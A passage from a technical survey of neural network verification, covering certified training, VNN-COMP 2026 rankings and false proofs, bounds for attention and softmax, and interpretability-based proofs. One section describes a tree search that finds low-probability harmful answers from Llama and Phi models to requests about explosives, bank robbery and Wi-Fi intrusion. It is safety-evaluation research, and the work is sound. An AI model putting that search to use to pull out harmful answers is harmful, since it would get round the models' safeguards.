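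| SDP-CROWN | 34.5% | 7.4 s |
| Affine-image propagation | 51.5% | 21.1 s |
| Affine-image propagation with branch and bound | 61.5% | 40.3 s |

Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 75.5 per cent on this network. A better shape gave better results here than an extensive search with a poor one, and it took less time. Cutting planes added little, though Chiu and colleagues tested only ℓ₂ changes, and most of the older methods were designed for boxes.

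Across five networks of this kind, affine-image propagation raised the share of images proved robust by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, and by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound. On networks trained to respond only gradually to changes in the input, the gains over SDP-CROWN were smaller, at 2 to 11.5 points without branch and bound. Upright ellipsoids already fit those networks fairly well.

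### Dividing the work between processors

The weights and coefficients of larger networks may not fit in one processor's memory. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models and tested both on a pair of graphics processors.

Tensor parallelism gives each processor a share of a layer's weights and calculations. For a network with one large layer, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, some units lie inside a divided part, and the program bounds those units by interval arithmetic to avoid constant communication between processors. The final bounds barely changed for a small network, but for one with three divided parts they moved by as much as 792. Those bounds were still sound, but probably too loose to prove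 anything.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor holds half of every weight matrix. The program assembles each complete matrix just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent for networks with at least 4,096 units in each layer.

This saving disappeared once branch and bound began. In one network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes but the slopes for all the cases under examination took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights made no useful difference. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. Until someone does that, extra processors will help more with a single pass over a wide network than with a complete proof.

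### Training networks that are easier to verify

A developer who controls the training can approach the problem from the other side and produce a network for which cheap bounds are already tight. This is certified training. Ideally, the training program would reduce the worst loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, but computing this loss is as hard as verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the two usual substitutes, which lie on either side of it:

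loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds.

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side. It runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on each training image and trains the network on the result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the resulting networks resist the attacks well, but that verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time.

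Certified training uses the right-hand side. The program computes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, and trains the network as if all of these could occur together. If the correct label still has the highest score, the bounds prove that the network is robust at that image. This training discourages weights like those in the example, where opposite signs on x₂ made the interval bound twice the true maximum.

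Interval arithmetic has worked best in training, even though it gives the loosest bounds of all the methods. De Palma attributes this to its relative smoothness and continuity. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which works poorly if the loss jumps when the weights change slightly.

Training on interval bounds alone sacrifices a lot of accuracy, so current methods mix the two substitutes. One of the most successful, MTL-IBP, minimises

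w × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss on attacked images),

where the developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1. This mixture is no longer an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing. The proof comes afterwards, when a complete verifier checks the finished network.

Ladner and colleagues report current figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. They checked each network on 10,000 test images using the verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within ε alters the classification. An ε of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary digital image.

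| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

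Networks trained only for accuracy, which are often larger, classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Obtaining a guarantee therefore lowers accuracy substantially, even when the guarantee covers only changes that a person would hardly notice. At 8/255 the network misclassifies more than 40 per cent of unaltered images, which rules out most practical uses.

The timeouts may make the wide networks look worse than they are. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all its unsettled images turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 per cent, while the standard network's could reach at most 72.6 per cent. Better verifiers could therefore change which network a developer should prefer.

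Some of the apparent progress in certified training has come from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with the same automatic procedure and compared their whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better. One MTL-IBP network reached 79.9 per cent accuracy and 64.5 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 71.4 and 55.5 per cent for a network trained with the original interval method. At 8/255, the newer methods had almost no advantage in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 54.2 per cent accuracy and 35.3 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 52.6 and 35.1 per cent for the original method.

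All four pairs of figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were nearly always worse. How much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the original interval method reached 98.5 per cent accuracy and 94 per cent certified accuracy, even though each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

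Two of the 2026 papers try to recover some of the lost accuracy by training a new network to match a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma matches the teacher's values just before the final layer and uses interval bounds to keep the new network verifiable. The resulting networks were much easier to certify than their teachers and balanced accuracy and certified accuracy better than earlier methods did. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's final scores instead. In a direct comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching the values before the final layer.

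## How far verifiers reach: competition results and errors

Researchers usually choose their own networks, computers and time limits when testing a new verifier, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, tests all entrants on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report the verifiers' results on 3,373 properties in 24 problem sets that at least half the entrants had voted to include, and on 245 properties in six less popular sets.

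### Rules and scoring

Each team picked one of three rented machines that cost the same. One had 64 processors and no graphics card, and the others had fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the 13 teams picked the one with 32 processors and a 24-gigabyte card. Whoever proposed a problem set also chose its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per property for a small sentence classifier to an average of an hour for an aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs. Each set was supposed to take no more than six hours in total, but two sets exceeded this.

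A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points. A wrong answer lost 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each set got 100, which gave every set equal weight. For most properties nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. If it did, the other was judged wrong.

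The competition awards points for correct answers, even when the tool has not proved them. The penalty for a wrong answer is harsh, but guessing still gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and answers that the property holds if those values do not violate it. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox received credit for 115 of them and no penalties, and it got the maximum score on two other sets.

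### The 2026 ranking

These are the results for the 24 main sets:

| Place | Verifier | Score (out of 2,400) | Properties settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
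| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, settled 94 per cent of the properties. It proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to 1,182. It settled every property in 13 of the 24 sets, and all 245 in the less popular ones. The overall figure is slightly flattering, because almost a third of the properties come from SafeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers on which α,β-CROWN settled everything. Without that set its share is 91 per cent.

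Vibecheck, an AI-written newcomer, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It benefited from published methods, such as the slope optimisation that α,β-CROWN's developers had worked out over several years, but it still scored within 3 per cent of the winner and received no penalties.

The penalty column combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. NeuralSAT incurred 86 of its 94 penalties on SafeNLP, where it settled 963 of 1,080 properties but still scored zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have finished third.

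SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without splitting any cases. The more elaborate verifiers beat it mostly on proofs, since it found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs.

Entrants could tune their programs to the problem sets, and α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed seven of the 24 main sets. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König and colleagues, 2024), an independent assessment, compared verifiers on 79 networks from an ordinary user's viewpoint. No single verifier dominated, and some did well where others failed. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 sets, so it now comes close to dominating, at least when its developers choose the settings.

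### Why the number of weights misleads

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of weights and biases, but this number predicts difficulty poorly:

| Problem set | Weights and biases | Inputs | Properties | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
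| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 35% |
| Collins, remaining life of parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 55% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
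| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |

α,β-CROWN did worst here on the vision transformers, which have about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, which are harder to bound tightly.

The size of the input set matters too. The VGG16 specifications range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. α,β-CROWN settled 15 of the 18 in less than half a minute each, but the other three took more than 17 minutes each. If only a few pixels can vary slightly, most units may be fixed on or off, even in a very large network, and the verifier does not need to split them.

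When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the units. Halving both ranges of a two-input network produces four smaller problems, but halving every range of a network with 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷². The lattice networks' few inputs help explain why five verifiers settled all the lattice problems, even though the largest of those networks has 67 million weights.

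A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. One set concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone, and Ladner and colleagues list its network as having six inputs and only 275 weights and biases. The set's properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, whereas a robustness property would cover a small neighbourhood. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, but PyRAT and NNV proved none.

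Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but units that were fixed as active or inactive become undecided. On a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled every case and PyRAT settled 78 per cent.

Training affects the weights in a similar way. Among the certified networks described in the previous section, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of 8/255 had fewer timeouts than the one trained for 2/255, even though its input sets were larger. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 properties of such networks, or 63 per cent. In earlier runs, 36 of the 60 had each taken it more than 100 seconds.

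The percentages also depend on how the proposers selected the problems. For the vision transformers, they left out images for which a simple bound already proved the property or an attack found a counterexample, so the 61.5 per cent applies to the harder images that remained. The share settled does not measure how good the networks are, because counterexamples count as well as proofs. In the traffic-sign set, all 36 of the answers α,β-CROWN found were counterexamples, and no entrant proved any property.

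### The change since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller event, with seven verifiers in the final ranking, 16 main problem sets and nine additional ones. α,β-CROWN won that year as well, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The points for right and wrong answers were the same in both years, but the problem sets differed, and a score measured against the best entrant cannot show whether the whole field improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding sets to track progress from year to year.

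Some changes to the tools show the pace more directly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers introduced a method that removes parts of a case once they are settled. They reported that it could cut running time by more than half on stability problems like those of the drone controller. PyRAT's developers moved from a machine without a graphics card in 2025 to a machine with one in 2026.

The ACAS Xu networks have not changed, so results on them can be compared over a longer period. In 2017 Reluplex took about ten days to run on 171 combinations of network and property and left five unsettled. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 combinations in the set, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of this gain.

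### When nobody can refute a proof

A competition can detect a false "proved" result only if someone finds a counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, typically in about a second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and Vibecheck 111. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the proposers had already removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers.

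ACT's developers may have found a much better method for these networks, or their program may contain an error, and the competition results cannot show which. ACT settled only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 properties, which gives some reason for caution, and a competition result has been wrong before. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou reported proofs of every vision-transformer property in the 2023 competition. The organisers later found this result unsound and traced it to problems with an external solver.

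Zhou and colleagues built a set of test problems whose right answer they know is "false". They used small networks and random data, such as 5-by-5-pixel images with arbitrary labels. For each of ten inputs per network, they picked a random point close to the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network answer correctly everywhere else in the region.

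The two goals conflict because a network that learns to resist one attack can lose its resistance to an earlier one. The training program therefore kept the attacks from the latest 300 rounds and trained on all of them. It also aimed for only a small error at the planted point, since a large one would have made the point easier to find.

The researchers then attacked the finished networks with projected gradient descent (1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps) and other attacks. They discarded every case in which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. The specifications for two of the networks allowed changes of 0.2 or 0.5, but the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, so random testing would almost never find such small regions of misclassified inputs.

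The property in each planted case was false, so any verifier that reported "proved" on one had to be wrong. The researchers added an ordinary case for every planted one so that developers could not assume that every property was false. They ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou.

Three of the verifiers gave false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of all ten planted properties of one network with tanh units and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems but did not find the exact cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. On one such network with nine planted counterexamples, both reported nine proofs when they split on units. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN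 reported six and NeuralSAT three.

The cause was a library that both programs used to compute bounds. Its code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so that windows never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between verifiers is much weaker evidence when they share code, and an organiser who compared only these two would have seen them agree.

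PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, and none of the verifiers gave a false proof on the plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks. This suggests that the most widely used parts of the programs are reliable, but it does not prove them sound.

The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark, with 60 properties of two networks. Verifiers in the original study had found few of the planted counterexamples, but the best ones can now find many. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 properties and Vibecheck to 39. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on properties with confirmed counterexamples.

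A second set with known answers consists of 3-SAT problems translated into verification problems. Its proposer randomly generated 50 logical formulas that can be made true and 50 that cannot, with up to 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. 3-SAT is NP-complete in general, but these random examples were evidently not large or hard enough to make the best verifiers fail.

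### How two contradictory answers can both count

Competition organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. Rounding may make their result differ slightly from the verifier's, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification's conditions to within a small tolerance.

Letting counterexamples slightly exceed the input limits changed the question. The network used earlier to explain exact proof computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and its largest output is 2. A verifier that proves y ≤ 2 is right. But if the checker lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, another verifier can submit the counterexample (1.0001, 0), where the output is 2.0002. Both answers would then count as correct, although they contradict each other, because the second verifier found its violation in a slightly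 larger set of inputs.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid, and verifiers that returned "proved" lose points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other verifier loses points.

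The new rule rejects (1.0001, 0) but would still award points for (0.99998, 0), where the output is 1.99996, even though the property is true. The organisers accept this because a genuine counterexample close to the limit can also miss it slightly when different software runs the network.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this appears to have happened in a set about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, and none of the three was penalised, so at least one property must have earned points both as proved and as violated.

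Better checking of counterexamples cannot help verify answers like ACT's, which include no counterexample. Checking them would require a proof that a separate program could verify, like the certificates Marabou can produce. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

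## Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, like the small vision networks that were so hard to verify in the 2026 competition. Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by fixed weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score s for each token. The softmax function turns the K scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

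wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The layer's output is the average of the values with these weights.

### Products of two variables

A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed numbers. In attention, both the query and the key depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two variables. The graph of such a product is a saddle-shaped surface, and bound propagation needs one plane above it and another below. Splitting into cases helps less than it does with ReLU, because two cases make a ReLU unit exactly linear, while a product stays curved however finely the verifier divides the variables' ranges.

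Suppose q lies between l_q and u_q, and k lies between l_k and u_k. Since q − l_q and u_k − k are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives the first of these upper bounds. The second follows in the same way:

A = u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k,

B = l_k q + u_q k − u_q l_k.

If both variables lie between −1 and 1, then A = 1 + q − k and B = 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, B is −1 and A is 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is still −1, but A is −1 and B is 3. A verifier that Shi and colleagues published in 2020 always used A.

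The smaller of A and B would be a better bound, but it is not a plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write it as A − ReLU(A − B). They then replace ReLU(z) by the line αz, as verifiers of ordinary networks do, and get

qk ≤ (1 − α)A + αB,

which is a plane again and holds for every α from 0 to 1. In the example, α = ½ gives the constant bound 1, which is never more than 2 too high, while A alone can be 4 too high. The program chooses a separate α for each product by gradient search, much as α-CROWN chooses its slopes.

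Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. For each of 140 tasks per model, they searched for the largest distance they could prove one word's vector could move without changing the classification. The new method did little better than the 2020 verifier on models with one layer, but it proved distances up to 3.6 times as large on models with six. Depth matters because loose limits from one layer become the ranges of q and k in the next, which makes the planes there even looser.

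The search is slow, raising the average time for a six-layer model on one set of film reviews from 11 seconds to 974. A simpler version, which sets each α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, took 10 to 70 per cent longer than the 2020 verifier and improved the distance by up to 1.8 times, though it did worse in a few cases.

### An exact bound for softmax

Softmax causes a different problem, because raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 2 and 10, and the verifier wants a lower bound on their weighted average. Each score lies between 0 and about 1.1, so each exponential lies between 1 and 3. If the verifier bounds each weight separately, the minimum is 1/(1 + 3 + 3) = 1/7, so the average is at least 12/7, or about 1.71. No scores in this range produce that average, because the second and third weights would both have to be 1/7, which would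 make the first 5/7, and it can't exceed 3/5.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly. Raising one exponential while the others stay fixed always moves the average towards that token's contribution, so the minimum occurs where every exponential is at one end of its range. For K tokens this still leaves 2ᴷ combinations. They proved that the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them. It sorts the tokens by contribution, sets the lowest few to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and tries every possible dividing point. In the example there are four candidates:

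| Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 12/3 = 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 16/7 ≈ 2.29 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 36/9 = 4 |

The true minimum is therefore about 2.29. No sound method that uses only the contributions and the score limits can give a higher lower bound.

The exact softmax bound brought large gains on small image classifiers. One model split each picture of a handwritten zero or one into 16 patches and used each patch as a token. When every pixel could change by 0.03, a standard CROWN verifier proved robustness for 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images, and 77.8 per cent with the exact bound. On several small attention blocks, the method took less than 0.1 seconds per problem, while branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. The method also proved more properties than branch and bound in two settings.

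Results were much weaker on harder tasks. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. For a more complete model of clothing images, with ordinary layers after the attention, it rose from 5.6 to 14 per cent at a change of 0.02, although the model classified about 71 per cent of the images correctly. In tests on artificial attention problems, the method proved 18 per cent of properties with 4 tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16 and none with 32 or more, while a prompt to a language model can contain thousands of tokens.

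The remaining error comes from the rest of the verifier. A token's score and value depend on the same vector, but the calculation assumes the worst case for each independently. It also adds up the worst cases for different tokens, even if no single input produces them all. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested only models with one attention block, so they did not measure how these errors accumulate in a deep transformer.

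Certified training made image classifiers easier to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar approach, limiting how fast a model's output can change with its input, suits transformers badly. The limit prevents attention from having the sharp focus on one token that many tasks require, and the distances it certifies are too small to justify that loss.

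### Why text is an awkward input

Unlike a pixel, a word cannot change by a small amount and can only be replaced by another word. Liu and colleagues let a word's vector move anywhere within a small ball, and acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. A proof about the ball may then cover mostly vectors that no text produces and miss a synonym that lies outside it. They suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw a box around the vectors of chosen replacement words. The box contains these words but may also contain unrelated ones, and a counterexample may still be a vector that matches no word.

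Listing every possible text is practical only when the texts are very short. If each word in a ten-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, the sentence has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in such a set. It can avoid this only if the set has structure it can exploit, such as a pattern that all the texts follow.

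A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so every possible answer can occur, including harmful ones, unless the program excludes unlikely tokens. Without such exclusions, the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer is false for almost any model, and it is more useful to ask how probable a harmful answer is.

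### A proven lower bound on harm

Nazeri and colleagues address this question for a single prompt. They arrange all possible answers as a tree whose root is the empty answer. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of a path is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer counts as harmful if a classifier, which may be a program or a person, labels it so. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful.

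Suppose the model has a 0.01 probability of starting its answer with "Here" and, after that, a 0.2 probability of producing a forbidden word. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the search finds a separate harmful path with probability 0.0005, the bound rises to 0.0025. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the search can stop at any time and still give a valid lower bound. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson interval, this bound involves no confidence level, and it can be above zero even when the harm is too rare to show up in random samples.

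The full tree is too large to explore, so the program searches for paths that are likely and harmful. It averages the model's internal activity over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction of harm. It then extends the partial answers that are probable and close to this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still correct.

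Nazeri and colleagues tested three fairly small open models from 2024: Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They allowed each method about 1,000 generated tokens per setting. These results are for a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, with the program choosing only among the ten likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model and request | Harmful answers in random sampling | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Lower bound from the tree |
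|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0% | 0–26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0% | 0–5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ingredients of an explosive | 0% | 0–6.4% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 8.6% | 2.4–20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.6–16.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The tree method is most useful in the first three rows, where random sampling found no harmful answers. It proved that such answers were possible and produced examples, which developers can use in further training. Its bound can be very loose. In the last two rows, random sampling found harm in several per cent of answers, but the tree method's bound was many millions of times smaller, so 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ would be a very poor estimate of the risk.

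Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, whereas a lower bound can only show that the model is dangerous. In principle, an upper bound could be calculated from the explored tree by subtracting the total probability of all complete answers known to be harmless from 1. This might work for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses in the same few words. Longer answers vary so much that the explored ones would account for almost none of the probability, and the upper bound would stay close to 1.

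Each bound also holds for only one prompt and one choice of settings, so a rephrased request needs a new calculation. When the program could choose among 20 tokens instead of 10, the bound for Llama 3.1 8B on the explosives request rose from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

The classifier alone defines "harmful", and in most of the experiments it was a list of forbidden words. For the Wi-Fi request, an answer was harmful if it named any of three tools, including Scapy, a general-purpose networking library. This test would have flagged a warning not to use Scapy and missed an attack described without naming a listed tool. The proof is sound for the word list, which is a poor definition of harm.

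### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

The verifiers described so far use a network's weights but no information about what each part of the network does. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network implements, could supply that information. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether mechanistic interpretability leads to shorter proofs.

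The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The property was a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Unlike local robustness, this property is about whether the answers are correct.

The obvious proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the model's weights. They found that attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and that the model then copies whatever it attends to.

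The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes an average. Take the input (5, 9, 40, 12). If the model answers correctly on inputs that contain only 40, 12 and copies of 5, and on inputs that contain only 40, 12 and copies of 9, it must also answer correctly when 5 and 9 appear together. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. A second group of proofs also uses the fact that attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and treats all small enough numbers as the most harmful one.

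| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. Further savings in arithmetic reduce the guaranteed accuracy much more. The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simplified versions and have to assume that whatever the simplification leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the actual error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof established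 almost nothing about accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this method as a test of interpretability research, since a more faithful explanation should give a better bound for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this in their models, and Wu and others later found the same for networks that carry out group operations from algebra. But in each case people had to write the proof by hand for one model and one task.

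*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof compares the model with this description one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound reaches 0.40 after four layers. The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds for single layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

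Other researchers have changed the model to make verification possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used solvers to check small circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. At the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, Somani first had to remove one type of layer and replace attention units with short programs, and concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". Even then, isolating the bracket task exactly required all 144 attention units, so there was no small circuit to check. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether an attention pattern found on one input persists on nearby inputs. Its bounds loosen as models get wider, and in one GPT-2 layer the gap was 30.2 percentage points.

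### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states. Each symbol it reads moves it between states with certain weights, and it assigns a number to a text by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the products. Computer scientists already have algorithms for checking properties of these machines and deciding whether two are equivalent.

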